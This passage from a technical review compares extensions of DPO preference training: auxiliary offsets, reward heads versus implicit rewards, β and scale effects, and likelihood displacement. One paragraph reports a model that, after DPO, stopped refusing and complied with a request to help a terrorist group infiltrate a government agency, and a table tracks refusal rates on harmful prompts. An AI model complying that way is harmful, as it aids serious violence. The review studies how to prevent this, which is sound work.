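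Gopalan and colleagues also varied how much of the model they trained, from 25% to 100% of its layers. For the in-domain tests on the two smaller models, they also tried training only the last layer or only a small LoRA adapter inside it. They repeated each run with 20 random seeds and again measured accuracy by ranking. Accuracy generally rose with the number of trainable layers and levelled off beyond 75%. AuxDPO often beat DPO at the same capacity, and they report a clear advantage when only the last layer or the adapter was trained.

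The theory predicts an advantage for AuxDPO when the policy has fewer trainable parameters, because such a policy can express less of the true reward. It predicts a smaller advantage when the whole model is trainable, yet AuxDPO has a large lead in the main results, which come from full training. Its larger lead out of domain doesn't clearly follow from the theory either, since the corrections apply only to the training answers. Milder training would be a simpler explanation, since a positive offset weakens the policy's updates, which could limit overfitting to UltraFeedback. Running DPO with a lower learning rate, or with random offsets of the same size, would test this.

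### Results on written answers

In one experiment, Gopalan and colleagues did test answers that the model generated. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the MMLU-Pro questions and compared its choices with the correct ones. The table shows the share of correct answers overall and in four subjects. "Out" means training on UltraFeedback and "in" means training on MMLU-Pro.

| Subject | Before training | DPO, out | AuxDPO, out | DPO, in | AuxDPO, in |
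|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 25.37% | 27.06% | 39.26% | 46.60% | 51.95% |
| Biology | 55.93% | 52.44% | 75.07% | 76.50% | 86.87% |
| History | 38.06% | 32.55% | 47.41% | 54.96% | 64.58% |
| Law | 27.25% | 23.61% | 34.50% | 42.20% | 48.01% |
| Mathematics | 11.77% | 16.51% | 22.26% | 28.97% | 30.80% |

The strongest evidence for AuxDPO is its overall lead over DPO, which is 12 points after training on UltraFeedback and 5 points after training on MMLU-Pro. Both leads are large compared with the sampling error on thousands of questions. Training on UltraFeedback with DPO made the model worse at biology, history and law, while AuxDPO improved all three. IPO scored 31.73% out of domain and 47.17% in domain, and DPOP scored 32.64% out of domain and 48.25% in domain.

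The out-of-domain result is surprising, however, because accuracy in biology rose by 19 points even though UltraFeedback's pairs compare general chat answers and are unlikely to teach much of the subject. Training may have helped the model use knowledge it already had, or finish its answers in a form the scoring program recognises. Counting the answers the program could not read for each method would show how much of the gain came from format. Multiple-choice accuracy is also weak evidence of how well a model handles open-ended writing, and no person or language model judged free-form answers in any of these tests.

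### Memory use and replication

The corrections for 680,000 answers take up less than 3 megabytes of memory. The penalty needs much more because it uses the gradient of each answer's log-probability under the reference model, while ordinary DPO needs only the log-probability itself. For the 8-billion-parameter model, one full gradient takes up 29.9 GiB in 32-bit precision.

Gopalan and colleagues trained this model on eight GPUs with about 192 GiB of memory each. On six of them, AuxDPO used 82.4 GiB and DPO used 29.4 GiB. On the other two, AuxDPO used 55 to 56 GiB and DPO used 22 to 23 GiB. The memory holding data when measured was nearly the same on each of the six, at 17.4 GiB for AuxDPO and 16.25 GiB for DPO. The difference is mostly memory the software had set aside, probably for temporary peaks while it computed the extra gradients. They don't report training times, but the extra gradients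 must also take time. They also describe the reference model as "forward-only" in their settings, meaning that the program never computes its gradients, which conflicts with the formula for the penalty.

No independent replication of AuxDPO's experiments seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Wills and colleagues discuss the theory behind the method but don't rerun the experiments. A replication could record the corrections during training and compare AuxDPO with an otherwise identical run in which the corrections stay at their starting values. With one pass over the data, the two runs should produce nearly the same policy. If they don't, the code must do something that the printed algorithm leaves out.

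## Drawing the signal from the policy's own features

The DPO loss uses only a small part of what a policy computes. At every token, the network produces a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that summarises the text so far, and converts it into probabilities for the next token. An auxiliary signal can draw on the log-probabilities, on the hidden states or, as in AuxDPO, on gradients. None of these requires a second large model. They also add no new judgements about the answers, so without new labels, an auxiliary signal can only make better use of the existing preference pairs.

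### Margins from the policy's own confidence

The simplest version derives a required lead for each pair from the policy's own margin. α-DPO does this by blending the current policy into the reference model. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, gives the α-DPO loss as −log σ(u − c_α), where u is the policy's scaled margin and c_α is the required lead. The paper's gradient for this loss treats c_α as a constant.

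A simplified blend shows what this can do. Suppose the log-probabilities of the new reference are a share α of the policy's and a share 1 − α of the old reference model's, with a stop-gradient on the policy's part. The loss then becomes

−log σ(m − stop-gradient[α · m]).

If judges prefer A to B with probability p, training converges when the margin m satisfies σ((1 − α) · m) = p, which gives m = logit(p)/(1 − α). With p = 0.75 and α = 0.5, the margin is 2.20, compared with 1.10 for DPO. DPO would reach the same policy with half the β. In this version, the policy's confidence therefore adds no information about which answers are better and only lets the policy move further from the reference model.

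γ-PO, the method in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, compares the pairs in a batch with one another. Its loss is −log σ(m − γ_i), where γ_i is the target for pair i. Before each policy update, the program chooses the targets to minimise

−log σ(m_i − γ_i), averaged over the pairs, + τ · KL(p ‖ uniform).

Here p_i is γ_i divided by the sum of all the targets. The first term pushes the targets down, most strongly for pairs with small margins. The second keeps the targets similar, and a larger τ makes them more equal. Pairs that the policy already separates well therefore end up with higher targets than those it separates poorly.

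This shifts training only partly towards clear pairs. For two pairs with margins of 0.5 and 3, a fixed target of 1 gives gradient weights of 0.62 and 0.12. With targets of 0.8 and 1.2, the weights become 0.57 and 0.14, so the doubtful pair still counts about four times as much as the clear one, down from about five.

The γ-PO paper also presents the method as label smoothing that adapts to each pair. Label smoothing treats every label as wrong with a small probability ε, which weakens the push towards the labelled winner. The paper's theorem finds ε by equating the values of the two losses, which gives ε the wrong sign. For a pair with a margin of 0.5, lowering the target from 1 to 0.9 gives an ε of about −0.09 by this method, whereas equating the slopes gives about +0.02. The slopes determine the updates, so the comparison with label smoothing is sound, although the theorem doesn't establish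 it.

The experiments covered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model wrote five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and an outside reward model, ArmoRM, picked the best and worst as a pair. ArmoRM therefore influenced training through the choice of pairs, while the targets came from the policy alone. Adding γ-PO to DPO or to SimPO improved all four models on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. With DPO, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose by 1.0 to 2.8 points, against a standard error of about 1.2 to 1.5 for a single result. The Arena-Hard gains ranged from 0.4 points for Mistral to 14.1 for Qwen2.5.

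Simpler corrections achieved some of the same gains. Robust DPO, which assumes one rate of wrong labels for all pairs, raised Qwen2.5's Arena-Hard score by 10.9 points. β-DPO did slightly better than γ-PO on Llama 3. When 20% of Mistral's training labels were flipped at random, SimPO's average win rate was 24.7% with γ-PO, 24.4% with the β-DPO rule and 23.1% with neither. γ-PO lengthened training by less than 1%.

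### Asking which preference is stronger

The two methods above cannot detect when the policy's confidence is wrong. DPO-PoP, from *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, adds labels that help check that confidence. An annotator compares two preference pairs, often for different prompts, and picks the one where the preferred answer wins more clearly. These labels give information about the strength of a preference without numerical ratings.

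Let m_s be the policy's margin on the stronger pair and m_w its margin on the weaker one. The loss is

−log σ( m_s − stop-gradient[clip(m̂_w)] ),

so the stronger pair must lead by more than the weaker one does. The stop-gradient is essential. Without it, training could lower the loss by shrinking m_w, and would eventually reverse a preference that the annotator had only called weaker. The clip keeps the required lead between zero and a fixed maximum. The hat on m̂_w means that a slowly updated copy of the policy computes this margin, so that the target doesn't jump between steps. The method increases training time by 24% for the same number of steps.

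Only the stronger preference pair in each comparison trains the policy, so how developers match pairs affects how often each one is used. If they match pairs at random, the pair with the clearest preference trains the policy almost every time it comes up, a middling one about half the time, and the weakest never. Iterative sampling instead matches every pair with the same number of weaker ones, which gives weak preferences as much influence as strong ones.

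The main experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback and derived the strength labels from the dataset's scores. The labels therefore added information that plain DPO didn't have, though less than the scores contain. The table includes two methods that used the scores directly. "Pair accuracy" is the share of test pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly, and the win rate is how often UltraRM prefers a policy's answer to the DPO policy's.

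| Method | Pair accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | – | 11.7% |
| Score gap as required lead | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Score gap as weight on the pair | 72.1% | 77.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative sampling | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random matching | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

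Random matching produced the best answers, even though it ranked test pairs no better than DPO. Extra weight on strong preferences doesn't seem to explain this, because weighting pairs by their score gap helped much less. UltraRM was trained on UltraFeedback, but an independent reward model ranked the methods in the same order.

The 80% accuracy of iterative sampling rose slightly when random labels replaced the strength labels. The gain therefore seems to come from training more on weak preferences, which make up much of the test set, rather than from knowing which preferences are stronger. With random matching, uninformative labels reduced both accuracy and win rate, as expected if the labels matter.

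A second experiment used GPT-4.1 as the annotator instead of the scores, with only 5,000 preferences. GPT-4.1 agreed with the order of the UltraFeedback score gaps in 75.4% of comparisons. DPO-PoP won 62.2% of its comparisons with DPO, while the method that used the score gap as a required lead won 56.9%. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO-PoP and the score-gap method scored 11.1% and 10.4%, too close to separate, and DPO scored 7.7%. GPT-4.1's labels are an outside source of information, and each one requires reading four answers.

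### What a reward head learns that an implicit reward does not

Hidden states offer a different kind of signal. A reward head computes an answer's score as

score(x, y) = u · h(x, y),

where h(x, y) is the hidden state after the last token of the answer and u is a trainable list of weights of the same length. A standard reward model has such a head and can start from exactly the same network as a DPO policy. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the two with the same starting model, the same pairs and the same logistic loss. Any difference in how they rank new answers must then come from how they compute the reward.

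Their analysis holds the hidden states fixed and asks how one training step on a pair changes the reward of some other answer. With a reward head, the change is proportional to

h(new) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)].

The new answer's score rises if its hidden state is more similar to the preferred answer's than to the rejected answer's. The wording affects the score only through the hidden states, which tend to reflect meaning, so if the new answer makes the same point as the preferred one in other words, its score rises too.

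The implicit reward depends on the specific tokens in an answer. Suppose a model is trained to prefer "yes" to "no" as the answer to some question, and "certainly" and "never" are also possible answers. If the hidden states are fixed, each training step raises the logit of "yes" and lowers the logit of "no", but leaves those of "certainly" and "never" unchanged. The probabilities of "certainly" and "never" still change, because all the probabilities must sum to 1, but they change by the same factor. No amount of this training therefore raises the implicit reward of "certainly" relative to that of "never".

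Razin and colleagues proved this for one-word answers and fixed hidden states. On pairs of answers that don't occur in the training data, the implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy throughout training, whatever the hidden states are. The reward head eventually ranks such a pair correctly if the widest-margin boundary between preferred and rejected training answers does. How many pairs this covers depends on how well the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones.

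Longer answers can make the problem worse, because words share the probability at each position. Raising the probability of "yes" takes probability from "certainly", a likely alternative, and lowering "no" frees probability for "never". Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing answers as preferred and four disagreeing answers as rejected, then trained four small models, this time updating all the parameters. Both kinds of reward ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, reward heads were still 100% accurate, but implicit rewards were only about 2% accurate because they usually ranked the disagreeing answers higher.

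Real data contain far more varied answers, and the contrast is milder. The next table shows average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on the pairs named in the first column.

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Reward head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
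| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Reward heads do better than the implicit reward when the topic stays the same and the wording changes. In the third row, the implicit reward does better by ten points, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. The two therefore make different mistakes, which is the main reason to think that a signal from hidden states could add something to DPO even without new labels.

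An implicit reward can evidently rank answers well even when its model can't write good ones. This counts against another explanation for the gap, that an implicit reward has a harder task because the same model must also be able to write the good answers. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, in which a route must visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the reward head's 98.0%, although its policy never produced a valid route.

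Results from the benchmark *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) agree with those on rewording. Zhou and Li had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 prompts in clearly different styles, such as terse and formal or long and casual. They then wrote new prompts, each calling for one of the four answers. A model passes a comparison if it gives the suitable answer a higher reward than an unsuitable one, so guessing scores 50%.

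The implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B DPO averaged 55.4%. Skywork-Reward Llama 3.1 8B, an explicit reward model, averaged 64.7%, but its training data differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the head. The explicit reward model from the Tülu 3 project, a closer match because it shares a backbone with the DPO policy, scored 62.7%. On the harder task of picking the suitable answer out of all four, where guessing scores 25%, the Tülu 3 reward model succeeded 39.3% of the time and the DPO policy 31.1%. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and the benchmark tests sensitivity to style more than judgement of quality.

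### One network for writing and scoring

If a reward head shares its hidden states with a policy, training one can damage the other. A new head starts with random weights, and its early gradients can distort features that the network acquired in pretraining. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, addressed this with the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM). It keeps the original layer that predicts words next to the reward head, and trains both on the same hidden states with the loss

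(1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text.

L_reward is the usual loss for reward models. L_text is a loss on the word predictions, which keeps the hidden states useful for writing. Yang and colleagues tried three versions of L_text: the DPO loss, the DPO loss without a reference model, and a loss that only raises the probability of preferred answers. All three use the existing preference pairs, so GRM needs no additional data.

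They trained Gemma 2B on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data, and also tested it on two datasets with different prompts and answers. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Training pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features, trained head | 40,000 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Frozen features, trained head | 400,000 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
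| Everything trained | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Everything trained | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| GRM, preferred answers only | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| GRM, preferred answers only | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| GRM, DPO loss | 400,000 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 |

The text loss helped most on unfamiliar data and with fewer pairs. With 40,000 pairs, GRM nearly matched an ordinary reward model trained on 400,000, and did better on both unfamiliar datasets. With 400,000 pairs, an ensemble of three ordinary reward models came close to a single GRM.

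GRM with the DPO loss is almost a DPO policy with a reward head attached. Its results suggest that a policy and a reward head can share hidden states without harming the head. They don't show how the head affects the policy, because Yang and colleagues used the network for scoring and trained a separate policy on its scores. They also left the score out of the DPO loss, so the results don't show whether the score would be a useful offset.

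Sparse autoencoders offer another way to protect features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Developers can often match individual features to recognisable topics or styles. A feature-level constraint adds a penalty when training moves the activity of these features away from that in the reference model. DPO's reference model restrains only word probabilities, but this penalty would also restrain internal changes that leave those probabilities the same, at least those the autoencoder captures. The features come from separate training on large amounts of text, which counts as outside information, though it contains no preference labels.

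### Richer features and contradictory judges

It seems natural that more detailed features should always give a better reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that they can also expose contradictions among the judges. Let p be the share of judges who prefer one answer to another. Features may fail to distinguish some answers, so let p_f be the average of p over all pairs that look the same to the reward model. The gap between a reward model's loss and the lowest possible loss then splits into two parts:

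average KL(p ‖ p_f) + average KL(p_f ‖ σ(score gap)).

The first part is the information that the features discard. The second is what is lost by fitting the remaining information with a single score per answer. More detailed features tend to reduce the first part but can increase the second.

In their example, two thirds of the judges prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Such circles can arise when different groups of judges value different things. Features that distinguish all three answers keep all the information, but no scores can reproduce the circle, and the best fit gives every answer the same score. Features that treat A and C as the same answer hide the circle, because the average preference between that merged answer and B is an even split, and all the loss comes from the discarded information.

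The total loss is 0.057 per pair of different answers in both cases. In general, more detailed features can't make the best achievable fit worse, because a reward head can ignore them. But Dong and colleagues found that the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features, in simulations and on ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi. That minimum probably results from how they fitted the rewards, for instance from incomplete training, rather than from the two-part split itself. Once the features distinguish the answers, better features will not reduce any remaining loss due to circular preferences.

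The result extends to DPO, with the implicit reward in place of the head's score. A policy builds its reward token by token, so the relevant features are those of every partial answer, not just the finished one. Dong and colleagues show that this does not change the loss caused by contradictions if the features identify each partial answer's position and shared beginnings. Their printed lower bound on DPO's loss has a factor of 8, while their bound for reward models has a factor of 2. The inequality they use supports only the factor of 2, and the example with A, B and C violates the larger bound when the features merge A and C.

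They also found no guarantee that training the features and the reward together reaches a good balance. In their setup, each round makes high-scoring answers more common in the data, and the process can settle only when all the remaining answers have the same score. Because this setup involves repeated rounds of sampling from an improving policy, we can infer little from it about training on a fixed set of pairs.

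### Computing an offset from hidden states

These results suggest a design that combines DPO with a small network on top of the hidden states. Let f be such a network, perhaps a single linear layer, that turns a hidden state into a number. The loss would be

−log σ( m + f(h(x, y_w)) − f(h(x, y_l)) ),

with f trained together with the policy and discarded afterwards. None of the methods described so far computes its offset this way, so the case for the design rests on related experiments.

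Its clearest advantage over AuxDPO is that all answers share one correction network. What the network learns from early pairs carries over to later ones, even in a single pass over the data and even when the pairs have no answer in common.

The same sharing makes it easier for the network to learn preferences that the policy should learn. As in AuxDPO, the labels determine only the sum of the margin and the offset. If a small training step changes the offset four times as much as the margin, then on a pair where the sum should reach 1.10, the offset supplies about 0.88 and the policy only 0.22. The results on rewording suggest that the policy would lose distinctions in meaning, which a reward head readily learns, and could be left with whatever depends on particular words.

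Developers could avoid this by training f on the pairs first, freezing it and subtracting its score difference, as MODPO does with an outside reward model. The other remedy is AuxDPO's constraint, but developers would have to replace it with a penalty. Imposing the constraint exactly would again leave nothing to learn, because a linear layer on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has only 4,096 weights, far fewer than the policy has parameters.

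The hidden states could come from the frozen reference model. A program would compute them once and store them, which takes about 5.6 gigabytes for 680,000 answers at 16-bit precision. The offset would then change only when f changes. In the GRM experiments, however, accuracy with frozen features stayed near 64% regardless of how many pairs the head was trained on, compared with 72% when the whole network was trained. Razin and colleagues' good results on rewording also came from heads whose underlying networks were trained, so they may not fully carry over to frozen features.

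Live features come from the policy and improve as it trains. If gradients flow through them, though, training can lower the loss by changing the hidden states so that f predicts the label, without making the preferred answer any more likely. A stop-gradient on the hidden states prevents this. The head would still learn from the current features, but it would have to adapt as they change. An intermediate option is to fine-tune a copy of the policy as a reward model and then freeze it, which amounts to using an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs.

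Reward heads usually take the last layer's hidden state at the final token as input. That layer is used directly to predict the next word, so an earlier one might hold a more general summary of the answer. Checking this takes little compute: fit a linear head to each layer of the frozen model and compare their accuracy on held-out pairs and on paraphrases. The choice of token matters less. Razin and colleagues also trained heads on the hidden states of all the tokens in an answer, and found that this didn't account for the difference between reward heads and implicit rewards.

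A network that scores each answer separately can't fit circular preferences, for the same reason that AuxDPO can't, but one that reads both answers' hidden states together could. In the example with A, B and C, it would output an offset of 0.69 in favour of A over B, B over C and C over A. The policy's margins could then all stay at zero, and the policy would no longer have to learn an arbitrary compromise from contradictory labels. But this network is also more flexible and could absorb ordinary preferences even faster.

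The offset matters only through its effect on the policy. To test that effect, researchers can measure ranking accuracy on held-out pairs with the offset and with the policy's margin alone, then have judges compare the written answers. If accuracy is high with the offset and low without it, the network, rather than the policy, has learned the preferences. The held-out pairs should include new subjects as well as new wording, since reward heads trained on UltraFeedback did worse than implicit rewards on mathematics and code. A control run with the hidden states shuffled among the answers would show whether any gain comes from the features or from weaker updates.

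## Keeping the training stable

Even a perfectly accurate auxiliary signal can spoil a training run, most simply by being on the wrong scale.

### Scores and margins in different units

The implicit margin m is measured in log-odds, so a margin of 1.10 means that the policy predicts a 75% preference for the first answer. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss uses the same unit, but a ten-point rating or a sum of logits doesn't. Suppose such a signal gives one pair an offset c of +8 and another an offset of −8. With the loss −log σ(m + c), the gradient weight at m = 0 is σ(−c), which is about 0.0003 for the first pair and 0.9997 for the second.

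The pair with +8 then has a weight of 0.0003, about 1,500 times less than in DPO, so the policy learns almost nothing from it. The pair with −8 has a weight of 0.9997, which is only twice the DPO weight but falls much more slowly as the margin grows. At a margin of 3, an ordinary pair's weight is down to 0.05, while the −8 pair's is still 0.99. At β = 0.1, its weight falls to one half only when the log-ratio gap reaches 80. Squared losses don't cap the weight at 1, so at the start of training a target of 8 produces a gradient eight times as large as a target of 1.

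Developers can divide the scores by their standard deviation, clip the offset, or pass it through a smooth bounded function. The table shows the gradient weight at m = 0 after each treatment, assuming a standard deviation of 4.

| Treatment | c = +8 | c = +4 | c = +1 | c = −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.9997 |
| Divide by 4 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Clip at ±2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
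| Use 2 · tanh(c/2) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.88 |

Dividing the offsets preserves their relative sizes, but it also weakens the small ones and can still leave an extreme outlier too large. Clipping leaves small offsets unchanged but gives +4 and +8 the same value. The smooth function keeps +8 above +4, but only by a small margin.

All three also change what the policy learns, because the best margin depends on c. Clipping the difference between two scores can also create contradictions. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, then A leads C by 4. Clipping at 2 reduces that last lead to 2, and no set of scores can produce all three leads. Bounding each answer's score before taking the difference avoids this problem, as AuxDPO does by capping each correction.

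Subtracting an average also needs care. Subtracting the same average from both responses' scores has no effect on their difference. But subtracting an average from the differences themselves adds a fixed amount to the lead that the preferred response must have over the rejected one. α-DPO does this deliberately. In the formula Kruzhilov gives, it standardises the policy's margins to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, multiplies them by α and adds a constant.

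In *C-3DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) describe a bounded alternative that turns two ratings into a soft label, as RPO does. A rating gap of 8 gives a label of 99.97%. An ordinary DPO label counts as 100%, so no rating gap can set a higher target than DPO already does.

### What β does when there is an offset

If G is the log-ratio gap, so that m = βG, the slope of the DPO loss with respect to G is −β · σ(−βG). The β inside the sigmoid sets how large a gap corresponds to a given strength of preference, and the β in front sets the size of each update. Lowering β at a fixed learning rate therefore increases the gap needed for the same strength of preference and makes the steps towards it smaller.

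Kruzhilov demonstrated the conflict by training Qwen3-4B with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The KL divergence from the reference model was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, and it hardly changed at the smallest β. Kruzhilov's explanation assumes that training on a pair effectively stops when the slope of its loss falls below a tolerance τ. Under this assumption, the slope is too small from the start if β is no more than 2τ, and the policy moves furthest when β is about 4.6τ.

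The usual optimisers, Adam and AdamW, mask most of this effect because they divide each gradient by its recent size. In two of Kruzhilov's runs, it returned at the start of training only when β was around 0.00001 or lower. β is usually much higher, though Llama-Nemotron used 0.00001. But Adam can't correct a scale mismatch between pairs, because it rescales their combined gradient.

With an offset, the best gap is

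G* = (logit(p) − c)/β.

For p = 0.75 and c = −0.5, the gap is 16 at β = 0.1 and 160 at β = 0.01, so lowering β magnifies the effects of the judges' preference and the offset equally. If the code also multiplies the offset by β, lowering β magnifies only the effect of the preference. For example, an offset of −5β also gives a gap of 16 at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 the gap is 115, and the offset's share of it falls from 31% to 4%. Anyone tuning β needs to know which version the code uses.

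A lower β also means that the offset largely determines the gradient weights for longer. With c = −2 and a gap of 10, the weight is 0.73 at β = 0.1 and 0.87 at β = 0.01, where the policy's progress has barely reduced it.

Kruzhilov's stopping rule extends to offsets, so a pair with offset c gets no effective training of its own if β is below τ · (1 + e^c). With Kruzhilov's estimate of τ, about 0.0006, the threshold is 0.005 for c = +2 and 1.8 for c = +8, which is far above any usual β.

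Dividing the whole loss by β removes the factor of β in front of the gradient without moving the optimum. Kruzhilov proposes this for DPO, along with a constant that makes the loss zero at the start of training. The division makes β easier to tune but doesn't improve the policy. With SGD it is equivalent to changing the learning rate, and benchmark scores over eight random seeds did not differ significantly once the learning rates were matched.

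### Why preferred answers lose probability

A correctly scaled signal can still cause likelihood displacement. Asadi and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which depends only on the margin between the two answers and so does not determine how probable either one is.

This explains why both answers can become less probable, but not why they tend to. One cause is the squeezing effect, which *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) analyses. Suppose the next token is A with probability 90%, B with 8% and C with 2%, and a training step pushes down only C. A step of size 1 lowers C's logit by 0.98 and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, A's by 0.90 and B's by 0.08. The new probabilities are 96%, 3.8% and 0.3%, so B loses more than half of its probability even though the step didn't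 target it.

If B were the preferred token at the same position, the part of the DPO update that raises the preferred answer would more than offset the drop in B's probability. But two long answers soon diverge, so their later tokens follow different text, and the push against the rejected answer can carry over to the preferred one where their hidden states are similar. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), which coined the term likelihood displacement, confirms that similar answers cause the worst failures and introduces CHES, a score based on hidden states, for finding such pairs.

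The fall in log-probability can be large. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a deliberately long run in which GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 dialogue pairs for 1,000 epochs. The average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for the preferred answers and from −259 to −437 for the rejected ones, and the margin between them grew throughout the run.

Displacement does little harm if the probability moves to equally good answers, but the loss does not ensure this. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a case in which Gemma-2B-it at first refused to help a terrorist organisation infiltrate a government agency. After DPO training, probability had shifted away from refusals and the model complied.

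Requiring larger margins can make displacement worse. A chosen answer with a reference log-probability of −40 can gain at most 40, which is an implicit reward of 4 at β = 0.1. If an offset requires a margin of 8, at least half of it must come from making the rejected answer less probable. The offset also keeps the pair's gradient weight high long after it would have shrunk under standard DPO.

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) found this pattern in SimPO, which has a fixed target margin and no reference model. They trained Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, SimPO overfitted at every margin from 0 to 2. The answers' log-probabilities fell sharply, and larger margins made this worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO did well, and a suitable margin helped.

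Each setting had only one run, and the model was small for the method. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the margin from that of the amount of training, since a larger margin keeps updates strong for longer. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the reference model acts as a margin that adapts to each pair, while a fixed margin is the same for easy and hard pairs. A learned offset could restore that adaptation, but only if the model can achieve the largest margins the offset sets.

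### Remedies for displacement

DPO-Positive (DPOP) penalises any fall of the preferred answer below its reference probability. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, give its loss as

−log σ( m − λ · max(0, −r_w) ),

where r_w is the preferred answer's implicit reward and λ sets the penalty's strength. Suppose the preferred answer's log-probability has fallen by 5 and the rejected one's by 20, with β = 0.1. The DPO weight is only 0.18. With λ = 5, the weight rises to 0.73, and the upward push on the preferred answer becomes six times the downward push on the rejected one.

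Cho and colleagues object that once the preferred answer is back at its reference level, the policy can still lower the loss just by suppressing the rejected one. DPOP can also work against an auxiliary signal, because it protects whichever answer was labelled as preferred. In the earlier MODPO example, a harmlessness score correctly reversed the judges' preference for the more helpful answer, and DPOP would resist that reversal.

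Adding a supervised loss on preferred answers is another common remedy, but its weight is hard to set, according to Cho and colleagues. At β = 0.1 and a supervised weight of 1, the supervised push starts out 20 times as strong as the DPO push, and the ratio grows as the DPO push weakens. Much smaller weights fail to stop the displacement. Their method, Bounded DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. With equal shares and β = 0.1, suppressing the rejected answer can then add at most 0.07 to the margin, so nearly all of the margin must come from the preferred answer. Bounded DPO guarantees that the preferred answer keeps at least half of its reference probability, but only for a single pair whose loss falls at every step. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

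C2-DPO, originally called C-3DPO, adds the missing second condition. One version penalises changes in the sum of the two log-probabilities. A margin of 1.5 at β = 0.1 then requires the preferred answer to gain 7.5 in log-probability and the rejected one to lose 7.5. Unlike DPOP's penalty, this condition treats both answers the same way, so it still allows an auxiliary score to reverse a preference. Asadi and colleagues report better MT-Bench scores than DPO's with models of up to 13 billion parameters. The published version, *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), also shows that the DPO loss follows from an objective whose KL penalty covers only the answers in the data. Under that objective, both answers tend to lose probability even at the optimum.

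*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a related term that conserves the pair's total probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the measure of distance from the reference model.

Luo and colleagues change the optimiser without changing the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original parameters. This favours solutions where small parameter changes raise the loss only slightly. The full method nearly doubles the computation, so their version, logits-SAM, perturbs only the output layer and adds 2 to 3% to the training time. Assuming fixed hidden states, they predict that logits-SAM slows the squeezing effect. In a run with Pythia-2.8B, it raised the probability of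 preferred answers and kept the probability of the model's most confident answers from growing.

With Pythia-2.8B and the same preference pairs, logits-SAM raised DPO's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers from 56.4% to 60.5% on dialogues and from 34.8% to 36.6% on summaries. The gain depends on the perturbation size. On dialogues, making it 100 times larger lowered the win rate against the starting model from 72.3% to 65.5%, below plain DPO's 70.5%.

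Luo and colleagues also tested whether Gemma-2B-IT would keep refusing harmful requests.

| Training | Refusals on training prompts | Refusals on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO after CHES filtering | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Both | 93.2% | 87.7% |

The test figures are all multiples of 1/65, which suggests that the test set has 65 prompts and that DPO's drop there amounts to one refusal. The gain from combining the methods is more convincing. CHES filtering removed half of the pairs, and a developer can apply it before adding any auxiliary signal.

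### Signals that change during training

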